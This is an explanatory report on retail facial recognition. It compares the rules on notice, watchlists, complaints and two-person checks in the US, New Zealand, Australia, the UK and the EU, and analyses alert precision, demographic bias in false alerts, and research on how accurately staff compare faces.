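Provision IV requires Rite Aid to write to each person it enrols, before or promptly after adding them, with the reason for the entry, how long it will last, how to get a copy of the picture and where to complain. When the company takes a potentially harmful action against someone because of an alert, it must also give that person written notice, before acting or, if that is not feasible, at the time. The notice must state when and where the alert occurred, what staff did and how that action related to the alert. The company may omit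 either notice when safety or the nature of the incident prevents it. Under such a rule, Matt Arnold, the Sainsbury's customer who saw his face circled on a monitor, would not have had to guess whether the software had flagged him.

The company must confirm a customer's complaint in writing within 7 days and answer it in writing within 30 days after that, so the process can take 37 days. In its answer, the company must say whether the alert was wrong, how it decided this and, in general terms, what it has done. The complaint procedure does not suspend the ban in the meantime, which could matter a good deal to someone who collects a prescription from the company.

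The procedure also handles false matches better than it handles people who were wrongly enrolled. The notice invites complaints about enrolment, but the company has to investigate only whether the alert was inaccurate and whether staff responded properly. In a case like Byron Long's, where the alert correctly pointed to the man in the picture, a company could answer both questions without watching the footage of the supposed theft. It would still have to remove an entry that had no reasonable basis during its monthly review, but the order does not say that a complaint must lead anyone to check whether the entry had one.

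Provision V lets the company keep biometric data only as long as it needs it, and normally for no more than five years. Provision VI requires clear notices in each store and online. The rest of the order mostly concerns data security, including outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

FTC orders bind only the company they name, as the law firm Baker Botts' *FTC order settling AI bias claim outlines some baseline best practices* points out, though they show other companies what the agency expects. The prohibition on unfair practices that the FTC relied on also applies to other retailers, and the FTC tells them in a post about the case to test, assess and monitor their systems. Bedoya calls the order a baseline and says nobody should take it as support for biometric surveillance in shops. He thinks there is a strong argument that some decisions should not be automated at all, and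 he asks legislators to write protections into law.

Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). The five-year ban on facial recognition had more than three years left, so no Rite Aid store ever used the technology under these conditions, and it is unknown how well the clauses would work in a busy shop.

### New Zealand's approval of one trial

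In June 2025 the New Zealand Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the Foodstuffs North Island trial had complied with the Privacy Act. His office had commented on the system's safeguards in advance. Although this arguably meant that the office was partly judging its own work, a regulator that waits until a system is in use can correct mistakes only after they have harmed customers.

His approval depended on how the company ran the trial, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner lists the main safeguards. The watchlist was for people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Only trained, authorised staff could use the system. The company could not use the images to train software, and it reviewed its systems when errors occurred. A retailer that used a shared watchlist or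 listed every petty thief could not rely on the same finding.

The Commissioner treated human checks as a condition of using the technology. The software came from overseas, and its developers had not trained it on the New Zealand population, so the Office of the Privacy Commissioner could not be confident that they had dealt with bias against Māori and Pacific people. Human checks were meant to reduce the remaining risk. This relies heavily on the two employees, whose own mistakes might affect the same groups. The Commissioner therefore also expected Foodstuffs North Island to monitor how skin tone affected the software's accuracy and how stores responded.

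He wanted other changes before the company made the system permanent or expanded it to more stores. The company's documents and system settings had to match what staff did, and it had to keep reviewing whether the system still reduced serious harm enough to justify its use. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner notes that the finding applies only to the trial, and the report sets out expectations in nine areas for other businesses to consider. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Warner quotes the warning that the result is "not a green light" for other retailers.

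### New Zealand's biometrics code

Binding rules followed within months, when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner issued the *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025). The code has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to existing ones since 3 August 2026. Bunnings therefore had to comply as soon as it switched on its first New Zealand cameras in April 2026, while Foodstuffs North Island had until August.

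Rule 1 requires a business to show that facial recognition is effective for its purpose and that no alternative with less privacy risk could reasonably achieve that purpose as well. The outcome depends heavily on whether the business describes its purpose as recognising banned people or as reducing assaults. If the purpose is reducing assaults, the business would need some evidence that extra guards work less well than facial recognition.

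The business must also have reasonable safeguards and reasonable grounds to believe the scanning is proportionate, taking account of its cultural impact on Māori. Under the Code, a public benefit need only outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the business must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". This gives retailers a legal reason to emphasise the safety of staff and customers over the value of stolen goods.

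A business that cannot yet prove its system is effective may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once, by up to six more. During the trial it can postpone the necessity test, but it still needs safeguards and grounds to think the scanning is proportionate.

Under Rule 3, a business must take reasonable steps to tell people clearly, before or as it scans them, that it is scanning, why, and whether they have an alternative. It must also tell them how long it keeps the data, how to exercise their rights of access and correction, and that they can complain to the Commissioner. The business must describe its own complaint procedure, "if any", so the notice rule does not itself require one or set a deadline like Rite Aid's 37 days. A business can also withhold notice if it reasonably believes that giving it would defeat the purpose of collecting the data. A sign at the door would rarely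 defeat that purpose, but a retailer might argue that telling an individual he is on the watchlist would.

The Code still applies when a retailer leaves the final decision to an employee. It covers systems that calculate an outcome, whether or not people assist or oversee them, and exempts only those that rely solely or mainly on human analysis. The Rite Aid order has a similar provision. Neither applies to a guard with a printed photograph or to a bar's ID scanner that only compares names and document numbers.

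Rule 8 covers checking the accuracy of biometric information before using or disclosing it. The rules on collection do not require a specific number of checkers. The Commissioner accepted a check by a second employee as one of the safeguards in the New Zealand supermarket trial, and a store that used only one checker would have to show that its safeguards were still reasonable.

### Australia: consent and notice

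In Australia the dispute was over whether a shop needs its customers' consent to scan them. The Privacy Act normally requires consent before a business collects this kind of biometric data. Exceptions include cases where the business reasonably believes it needs the data to lessen a serious threat to someone's safety or to act on serious unlawful activity. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, published a finding that Bunnings had broken the law by scanning customers without consent in 63 stores in New South Wales and Victoria between 2018 and 2021.

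Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal overturned the finding on consent and accepted that the company could use facial recognition for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. It upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly, left required information out of its privacy policy and lacked adequate procedures for complying with the law.

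Customers therefore have a right to know about the cameras but can refuse them only by shopping elsewhere. This is stricter than what Bunnings did at the time, but well short of what campaigners want. The case was about collecting facial data, so it settled little about how staff should check an alert or how a banned person can challenge one.

The tribunal's reasoning does not cover every use of facial recognition. In September 2025 Kind found that Kmart had unlawfully used it against refund fraud in 28 stores, a purpose much less connected to safety. The regulator published a non-binding guide for shops in November 2024 and updated it in 2026. In the original version, the regulator asks businesses to consider whether the technology is necessary and proportionate, what they tell customers, how accurate and fair the system is, and who supervises it. Before Bunnings restarts facial recognition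 in early 2027, it must correct the notices, policy and procedures on which it lost.

### The United Kingdom's case against Facewatch

British data protection law treats the face templates in these systems as a special category of data. A business that uses them to prevent crime must normally show that this is necessary and serves a substantial public interest, and must assess the risks to people before it starts. In 2022 the ICO told Facewatch that it had broken several of these rules.

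Before the ICO closed the case in March 2023, Facewatch agreed to concentrate on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, to appoint a data protection officer and to keep vulnerable people off the watchlist. The ICO based its decision largely on what the company told it about these improvements. The ICO said it was not approving blanket use of the technology and that each new use would need its own assessment.

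The first of those changes is hard to reconcile with Byron Long's ban two years later. He was barred over one alleged theft of goods worth £75, which was neither a repeated offence nor an obviously significant one. Either somebody believed he had done more, or the standard did not reach the people who approved his entry. Inspecting a sample of entries would have shown how closely subscribers followed the new policy.

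The ICO has been firmer with employers. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres, because the company had not shown why it could not use something less intrusive, such as ID cards. Shops have a better answer to that objection, since a banned thief will not show an ID card voluntarily. Since June 2026 British businesses have also had to give people a way to make data protection complaints and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, compared with the seven days Rite Aid would have had.

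### Two checkers under the European Union's AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets the clearest rule on how many people must check an alert. A business may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification systems, such as live facial recognition at a shop door, identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. National or EU law can relax the requirement for police, migration and border authorities, but not for shops.

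The Act requires two people to verify a match separately. In the account of Warren Rajah's removal from Sainsbury's, one employee compared his face with her phone and nodded to her colleagues. If they relied on her nod, only one person had verified the match. The Act's preamble says that the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the person operating the system, so an analyst at the supplier and a trained employee in the shop could satisfy the rule together. If no analyst had seen the alert, the shop would need two qualified employees on duty.

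The system must also log who verified each match, which database it searched and which image led to the match. An investigator could use this record to tell a false match from a wrong approach. But the two checkers confirm only who the person is, so the rule would not have helped Byron Long.

The EU has postponed the start of this rule from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Whether a shop may scan its customers at all still depends on European data protection law, not the Act, and that law rules out many of the systems that Article 14(5) would otherwise govern.

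### The duties compared

In the table, B marks a binding duty and G marks guidance or a regulator's expectation. The American duties bind only Rite Aid, and the AI Act's duties begin in December 2027.

| Duty | United States (Rite Aid order) | New Zealand | Australia | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | B: signs, and written notice to people enrolled or acted against | B: clear notice before or during scanning | B: reasonable steps to notify customers | B: information about the scanning and people's rights | B: data protection notice now; AI Act notice to people affected by decisions |
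| Enrolment standard | B: reasonable basis for each entry | B: accuracy check before use. G: serious harm only, no under-18s | B: reasonable steps to keep data accurate | B: accurate data. G: repeat or significant offences | B: accurate data under data protection law |
| Number of checkers | None set | G: two trained employees | None set | None set | B: two, verifying separately (AI Act) |
| Testing | B: before use and every year, including error rates by group | B: system must be effective. G: monitor effect of skin tone | G: assess accuracy and bias | B: risk assessment before use | B: supplier must test before sale (AI Act) |
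| Records | B: accuracy of every alert and action taken | G: documents that match practice | B: procedures for complying with the law | B: records of how data is used | B: log of matches and who verified them (AI Act) |
| Complaint route | B: confirmation in 7 days, answer within 30 more | B: Privacy Commissioner; business must describe its own process, if any | B: the business, then the regulator | B: the business, which must acknowledge within 30 days, and the ICO | B: data protection authority now; AI regulator under the AI Act |

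## How often an alert is wrong

Software at a shop door checks many people to find very few, so even a tiny error rate per visitor can make many of its alerts wrong. Suppose a large store has 10,000 visitors a day, five of whom are on its watchlist. The software detects 90% of the listed visitors and wrongly flags 0.02% of the others, or one in 5,000. On an average day it raises 4.5 correct alerts and about two false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 69%.

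How often an alert is wrong depends on three numbers: the share of visitors who are on the watchlist (p), the share of those the software detects (d), and the share of all other visitors it wrongly flags, known as the false alert rate (f).

precision = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the example, p × d is 0.0005 × 0.9, or 0.00045, and (1 − p) × f is 0.9995 × 0.0002, or about 0.0002. Dividing 0.00045 by the sum of the two products gives 69%.

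If a listed person instead comes in only once every two days, the software raises 0.45 correct alerts a day and still raises two false ones. Precision falls to about 18%, although the software's error rates have not changed. With these error rates, most alerts are wrong whenever fewer than about two visitors in 10,000 are on the list.

When bans keep offenders away, a smaller share of alerts is correct. If nine in ten offenders stop coming, as Sainsbury's says they do, nine in ten of the correct alerts disappear while the false ones continue. A supplier also cannot promise a retailer that a particular share of alerts will be correct, because that depends on how many listed people walk into that retailer's shops.

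### Longer lists and higher thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested how the false alert rate changes with the watchlist and the threshold. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. The researchers ran Corsight's software over the video twice. In one run, the watchlist included the volunteers' photographs, to measure how often the software detected them. In the other, it held only about 180,000 police custody pictures of other people, so every alert for a volunteer was false.

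At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software detected the volunteers on 89% of their walks and wrongly flagged them on 0.17%. The false alert rate rises roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so the researchers estimated one false alert per 5,700 passers-by for a list of 18,000 pictures and one per 57,000 for a list of 1,800. The detection rate hardly changes with the length of the list, because the software still has to match a listed person with their own picture.

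In the imaginary store with five listed visitors a day, those rates would give a precision of 96% with 1,800 pictures on the list, 72% with 18,000 and 20% with 180,000. This assumes that the number of listed visitors stays at five a day as the list grows. If ten times as many entries meant ten times as many listed visitors, correct and false alerts would rise together and precision would stay about the same. Adding people who live nearby and shop there may therefore lower precision only a little, whereas adding people from the other end of the country produces almost nothing but false alerts.

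The laboratory also measured how many more offenders the system misses at a higher threshold. The first three columns below give its results, with false alerts scaled to a list of 18,000 pictures. The last two apply them to the imaginary store.

| Threshold | Listed people detected | False alert rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 12 | 28% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 5.3 | 47% |
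| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1.8 | 72% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 63 | 83.1% | None observed | – | – |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 would prevent more than 11 false alerts a day, but the system would miss one more listed visitor about every three days. That looks worthwhile for a shop mainly concerned with theft. Raising it again from 60 to 63 would prevent at most one more false alert every two days, and the system would miss another listed visitor every five or six days. A store whose list consists of people who have attacked its staff might reasonably decide against the second increase.

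The figures for the highest thresholds are rough. The software raised only two false alerts at a threshold of 60 and none at 63, but finding none in about 4,000 walks does not mean there would be none among millions of shoppers. Shops are also likely to get worse results, because the volunteers' watchlist pictures were posed, evenly lit photographs taken on the day of filming, while a shop usually has a still from its CCTV. Even with good pictures, the detection rate at a threshold of 55 varied from 84% to 93% between filming days.

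### The New Zealand trial's numbers

The Foodstuffs North Island trial is the best source of counts from real shops. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner published the first three figures below, and the rest come from the company's evaluator.

| Stage | Number | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeats | 225,972,004 | |
| Alerts | 1,742 | 1 in about 130,000 scans |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 | 69% of alerts |
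| People approached | About 870 | About 50% of alerts |
| Wrong person approached | 9 | About 1% of approaches |
| Wrong person asked to leave | 2 | |

The 69% matches the precision in the invented example by coincidence, and it may not be the trial's precision. The Office's summary does not define "confirmed". If the 1,208 are the alerts on which the store's two checkers agreed, they could include false matches that both accepted. The other 534 could include false matches that staff rejected, alerts for listed people who left before anyone could compare the pictures, and alerts that nobody followed up. According to early results from Foodstuffs North Island, staff took no action in about a quarter of cases.

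Some of the uncertainty comes from incomplete notes and could have been avoided with very little effort. According to the inquiry report, as quoted by Sagen, the stores' notes on 70 cases did not make clear whether the person was a match or whether staff had approached them. In another 31, staff had approached someone but had not recorded whether the person matched, and three others were unclear. Sagen adds these 104 cases to the inquiry's estimate of up to 13 in which the checks failed, to get 117 potential failures. That is a fair upper limit, but a missing note is not evidence that staff had the wrong person. If all 31 people approached without a recorded match had been the wrong person, staff would have wrongly approached 40 people, nearly 5% of all approaches instead of 1%.

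Foodstuffs North Island made a much stronger claim, that with 1,742 alerts it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". This figure treats nearly every alert as correct unless staff discovered a mistake by talking to the person, and staff approached no one in about half the cases. O'Shea criticised the same method when the company announced early results of one misidentification in 1,747 alerts. Five misidentifications were already known by then, and O'Shea compared them with the roughly 875 people staff had approached, which gave a rate of one in 175. The final count of nine gives a rate of about one in 97. The number of people approached is the better basis for judging how often staff confront the wrong person, but it cannot be used to work out how often the alerts were wrong, because staff should already have rejected many of the false ones.

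The evaluator blamed all nine cases on the people doing the checks. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) repeats that explanation. But according to O'Shea, in all five cases known in October 2024, the software first made an incorrect match and staff then failed to catch it. A business that records only the staff error will retrain its staff and may overlook a bad picture or a low match threshold. Sagen reports that the Commissioner's office named the company's failure to check for low-quality images as one of four factors behind a serious misidentification.

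Even if all 534 unconfirmed alerts in the trial were false, the software would have wrongly flagged only about one scan in 423,000. That rate is far lower than the one visitor in 5,000 in the invented example, although the two are not quite comparable because the cameras could scan a shopper several times in one visit. Nearly a third of the alerts would still have been wrong, because listed people were also rarer than in the example.

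For the staff, alerts of any kind were rare. Each store averaged 70 during the trial, or about one every three days.

### From 90% to 93%

Foodstuffs North Island raised its match threshold from 90% to 92.5% during its facial recognition trial, after false matches had harmed two people, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025). The Commissioner recommended 92.5% for continued use, and the company has since raised the threshold to 93%. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's finding that no further harmful incidents followed the improvements. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the higher threshold reduced harm, because two incidents in several months are too few to show a trend and the company also retrained staff.

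The change also means that the trial's totals combine two settings, so they don't show how many of the 1,742 alerts the software would have raised at 92.5%, or how many listed people it missed after the increase. Corsight's false alerts roughly halved with every 3.5 points on its scale, but the New Zealand stores use software from another supplier, Vix Vizion, whose scale may behave differently. Foodstuffs North Island could show how the change affected false alerts by publishing the number of confirmed and rejected alerts at each setting.

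Journalists have adopted the companies' way of describing these scores. RNZ (2025), for example, wrote that a match in a later trial in Foodstuffs' South Island stores had to be "92.5 percent accurate". But the score is not the chance that an alert is right, which also depends on how many listed people visit and how many strangers the software could confuse with them. At Corsight's threshold of 55, precision in the imaginary store ranged from 20% to 96%, depending on the length of the list, whereas someone who read the threshold as a 55% chance would expect alerts just above it to be wrong almost half the time.

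### What Facewatch's 99.98% could mean

Facewatch puts its accuracy at 99.98%. It is unclear who measured this or what they counted, and the possible meanings are very far apart.

If the 99.98% figure is the share of shoppers not on the list who pass without an alert, the false alert rate is 0.02%, as in the invented example. In that case, 18% of alerts would be correct if one listed person visited every two days, and 69% would be correct if five listed people visited every day.

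The figure might instead be the share of all visitors whom the software handles correctly. The software in the example also reaches 99.98% on this measure, because on a busy day it misses an average of half a listed visitor and wrongly flags two others, for a total of 2.5 errors in 10,000. This measure is of little use when offenders are rare. In a shop that a listed person enters every other day, a system that never raised an alert would handle about 99.995% of visitors correctly.

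The most impressive possibility is that 99.98% of alerts point to the right person, which would mean that about 100 of the roughly 517,000 alerts Facewatch sent in 2025 were wrong. To establish this, someone would have to find out who the people in a large sample of alerts really were, including those staff never approached. They would also have to say whether they counted the alerts before or after Facewatch's analysts removed the doubtful ones.

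The figure cannot be the accuracy of each comparison between a visitor and a person on the list. If 0.02% of comparisons were wrong, a list of only 1,000 people would cause the software to wrongly flag almost one visitor in five, and no shop could use it.

The same doubt applies to Facewatch's 2023 claim that it was "detecting faces in live conditions and achieving an accuracy rate of 99.87%". If this figure measures the same thing as the later one, errors have fallen by more than four fifths, from 0.13% to 0.02%. Otherwise, the improvement may not be real.

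Facewatch named SAFR in that post as a developer that had worked to reduce bias. SAFR reports that its software is 99.687% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The same page gives a recall of 96.66%, so the software still missed about one in 30 true matches. The test also leaves out the shop's cameras and watchlist, so SAFR's figure cannot be used to verify Facewatch's.

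None of these measures covers what happens after the alert reaches the shop. The cases of Warren Rajah, whom staff mistook for someone else, and Byron Long, who should never have been listed, would both count as correct matches. Even a properly measured 99.98% would therefore not show how likely staff are to accuse a shopper wrongly.

### Differences by race and sex

The National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight's software gave false alerts much more often for some groups of people than others at low thresholds. At high thresholds, there were too few false alerts to judge whether the groups differed. The results below are for the full list of 180,000 pictures, with about 30,000 from each of the six groups.

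| Group | False alert rate, threshold 40 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.24% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 3.14% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Asian women | 4.34% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Asian men | 2.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| White women | 0.24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| White men | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 40, the software wrongly flagged Black women about 40 times as often as white women. It also flagged people in their twenties much more often than those over 41. The differences by ethnicity and sex were statistically significant at 50 but not at 55, and the laboratory classed the software as equitable at 55 with lists of 18,000 or fewer. But the software raised only seven false alerts at 55, all for Black or Asian volunteers, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Detection rates at 55 ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black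 men, a difference that could also be due to chance.

A low overall false alert rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Police guidance cited by the laboratory suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000 for most deployments. With a threshold of 50 and a list of 18,000, the software met this standard overall, at one in 1,900, but the laboratory judged the setting inequitable because the estimated rate for Black women was about one in 375. With a list of 1,800, the ratio between the groups was the same, but the laboratory judged the same threshold equitable because the rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700.

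The published percentages also imply that five of the seven false alerts at 55 were for one Black woman, whom the software wrongly flagged on half of her ten walks. Someone who closely resembles a person on a list can expect to be misidentified repeatedly, and single entries at Rite Aid caused the same problem on a larger scale. An average of one false alert in thousands of visits does not reflect how often this woman was flagged, and an operator that looks only at the average will not notice that the errors are concentrated on her.

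These results apply to one company's software, tested for police use on a list balanced by ethnicity and sex. A shop's list is unlikely to be balanced, and the laboratory notes that a list's composition can affect which groups get more false alerts. Facewatch and the New Zealand supermarkets would need tests of their own software on lists like the ones they use.

Retailers often refer instead to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from many suppliers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, algorithms make errors about one time in 1,000 in NIST's evaluations, depending on conditions, but accuracy is much lower with surveillance images of people who are not cooperating. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British police,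 calls NIST's tests a good starting point and leaves system owners to work out how the tests relate to their own use.

SAFR advertises that it placed second out of 103 in a NIST ranking of how evenly algorithms perform across demographic groups. The rank doesn't show how much SAFR's performance still differs between groups. Foodstuffs North Island says that NIST has evaluated its system's accuracy and demographic bias, and cites a page on the supplier's website.

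The company's trial could have provided some evidence of any bias against Māori and Pacific shoppers, but the company did not record ethnicity, citing privacy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data and AI ethicist, told O'Shea that he understood why staff would not want to ask, since he would be offended if someone in a supermarket asked whether he was Māori. He suggested that staff could have noted their own impression instead. Such notes would contain mistakes, but they might have shown whether the other misidentified shoppers were Māori, like the woman whom staff wrongly removed from a Rotorua supermarket. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, claiming that the technology was discriminatory.

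## How staff should check an alert, and how well people do it

An employee who gets an alert has to make two comparisons. She has to compare the photo taken at the door with the watchlist photo and decide whether they show the same person. She also has to find that person in the shop and decide whether the customer in front of her is the one photographed at the door. A mistake in the first comparison can let a false match through, and a mistake in the second can lead her to approach the wrong customer.

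Comparing the watchlist picture with the door picture should be harder than finding the customer in the shop. The watchlist picture may be a year old and come from a CCTV camera at a bad angle, and the person may have grown a beard since. The door picture is only minutes old, so the customer still has the same coat, bag and shoes. Yet in both of the publicised Sainsbury's cases of 2026, the companies say the software was right and staff went to the wrong customer.

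### Two wrong approaches at Sainsbury's

The Independent's *Sainsbury’s shopper felt like a ‘criminal’ after facial recognition error* reports that when staff told Warren Rajah to leave the Elephant and Castle branch, the person they were looking for was also in the shop. Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* reports that staff asked to see his "bar code", and he showed them his Nectar loyalty card because he did not know what they meant.

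It is unclear which picture the employee had on her phone when she compared it with Rajah's face and nodded to her colleagues. If it was the watchlist picture, she was judging him against an older photograph, although the camera had taken a new one at the door minutes before. If it was the new picture, his clothes should have ruled him out, unless it didn't show the other person's clothes. Facewatch keeps pictures cropped to the face, and if its alerts use the same crop, they leave out clothes, the most useful evidence for finding someone in a shop.

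This almost certainly happened on 27 January 2026. The Independent gives 27 January, and Eastern Eye says it was a Tuesday, which matches that date. IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners* says it was in September, but in September 2025 Sainsbury's had the system only in Sydenham and Bath, not yet in Elephant and Castle.

On 6 August 2026, two managers at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold while he waited at a self-checkout for someone to approve his alcohol. He told BBC London that a member of staff said the AI had identified him, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Facewatch told Asian Trader that it had sent "a correct alert" and that the retailer had mishandled it. The alert concerned another person linked to an earlier incident, according to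 IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facing Scrutiny Over 200-Store Facial Recognition Expansion After Misidentification Chaos*. On that account, staff approached the wrong person, as in Rajah's case, but this does not explain why Arnold saw his own face circled in red on a monitor.

Sainsbury's has confirmed that an alert can stay on staff devices for up to an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure*. Many customers finish shopping sooner, so a manager who picks up an alert after 40 minutes may be looking for somebody who has already left. If she assumes he is still in the shop, she is likely to pick whoever looks most like him. Nobody has said how old the alert was when the managers approached Arnold.

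Arnold said afterwards that a shoplifter does not scan a whole trolley of shopping and swipe a loyalty card. This was a good reason for the managers to look at the picture again, which would have taken less than a minute. It did not prove innocence, because someone who has stolen from a shop may still pay on a later visit.

### Comparing the faces of strangers

Most people recognise a friend even in a poor photograph, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can compare two strangers. Psychologists measure that skill with the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which people decide whether each pair of photographs shows one person or two. The short version has 40 pairs, half of which show the same person twice. The photographs are front-facing and were taken on the same day in similar lighting, but the 40 pairs are the hardest from a set of 168, according to *Face recognition ability does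 not predict person identification performance*. People average about 81%, and guessing would give 50%.

Professionals do no better on the test. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) gave it to 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who averaged 79%. In another experiment, officers had ten seconds to compare each student, in person, with a photograph on a laptop. They accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6% of the genuine ones.

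Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a shop employee comparing a picture with a customer. The task was easier in some ways, because the photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor's picture from 17 students of the same sex, who did not look much alike. But the officers could not use clothing as a clue, which made it harder.

Passport officers with many years in the job did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues point out that the officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. The same is true of shop staff. An employee who turns away an innocent customer will probably count it as a success if the customer leaves without complaining.

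The researchers also asked 27 officers and 38 students to compare photographs that were often taken two or more years apart. Together, they correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of those that showed different people. Ageing makes a person look less like their old picture without making strangers look more like it. An old watchlist picture may therefore lead staff to let in a banned person more often than it leads them to accuse someone else.

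### Lookalikes chosen by software

In a shop, staff have to compare pairs of faces that the software picked because they look alike. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a task of this kind from the Australian Passport Office. Software compared a new applicant's photograph with more than a million passport pictures and showed the eight most similar faces. Participants had 18 seconds to say which of the eight, if any, was the applicant. In half the trials, the applicant was not among the eight.

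| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists in their work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Shop staff are probably wrong less than half the time, because picking from eight faces is harder than judging one pair, and some of the passport pictures were about ten years apart. But the age of the pictures cannot explain all the errors, because participants made about as many when the applicant was not among the eight. White and colleagues suggest that software searching a huge collection finds strangers who are easier to mistake for the applicant than those researchers pick by hand.

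A long watchlist has two disadvantages for a shop. It causes more false alerts, and it is more likely to include someone who closely resembles an innocent visitor. Staff then have more false matches to reject, and each is harder to spot. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches, but those that remain are the most convincing.

The specialist examiners missed the right face about as often as everyone else, but did better because they picked the wrong face less often. This suggests that they were good at noticing differences, which is the skill a shop needs. The study included only seven examiners, so it cannot show whether this skill came from talent, training or working alongside other specialists.

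### Seeing the software's answer

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can ignore a computer's verdict. They showed 30 students 210 pairs of faces, 195 of the same person and 15 of different people. Each pair came with a label that read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%. The researchers told the students that some labels were wrong and that they should ignore every label.

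| Label | Correct when the pair showed one person | Correct when it showed two people |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81% | 69% |
| Unresolved | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong | 72% | 61% |

The bottom right-hand figure corresponds to a false match in a shop, where the software has labelled two different people as the same. The students accepted that wrong label 39% of the time, but they also mistook two people for one 37% of the time when the label was "unresolved". Results with right and wrong labels differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from results with "unresolved" labels. The 39% is a rough estimate because each student saw only three pairs of different people with a wrong label.

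The experiment therefore supports hiding the software's verdict from the checker, but it also suggests that most mistakes would happen anyway because the faces are hard to tell apart. Wrong labels again reduced accuracy in two further experiments, in which Fysh and Bindemann asked people to check the labels or encouraged people to rely on them.

The pressure to agree may be stronger in a shop. The students were warned that some of the labels were wrong, whereas Sainsbury's describes the system to the public as 99.98% accurate. According to IBTimes UK, Facewatch says that extra checks are meant to remove the other 0.02% before an alert reaches staff. An employee who believes this has little reason to look closely. Retailers could tell staff how many of their own store's alerts turned out to be wrong last month.

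### Training, selection and rare errors

Sainsbury's promised more training after both incidents. Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech* reports that, after Rajah's removal, the company was giving staff more training to make sure they consistently followed its safeguards. Such training could help if staff had skipped a step, such as looking at the door picture. There is much less evidence that training makes people better at comparing faces. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course that taught them to break a face into parts and compare each one, but they scored no better than the public.

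Telling people after each attempt whether they were right has shown more promise, although White and colleagues describe the gains as modest. Choosing people who are already good at the task looks more effective. Some of the Sydney officers got every answer right, while a significant proportion scored below 70%. Other studies have found that such differences persist when people retake the test. A store with ten employees probably has one or two who are much better at this than the manager, and a test that takes a few minutes could identify them.

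The original Glasgow test is a little too easy for this purpose because its pictures are uniform. A newer version has 80 pairs that vary in head angle, expression and distance from the camera, according to *Globally famous, locally recognized*. A retailer could also make its own test from pictures of employee volunteers taken at the door, to measure how well staff match faces in pictures from the shop's own cameras.

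People also miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. White and colleagues cite an identity-check experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people became worse at detecting false identities when these made up only 10% of cases. In the imaginary store with five listed visitors a day, one alert in ten is likewise false at a match threshold of 60. Better software could therefore make staff more likely to miss the false alerts that remain.

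A higher threshold would usually still be worth having. At a threshold of 55, that store gets 1.8 false alerts a day, and if staff accept 30% of them, they wrongly confirm about one every two days. At 60, it gets 0.5 a day, and even if staff became careless enough to accept half of them, they would wrongly confirm only one every four days.

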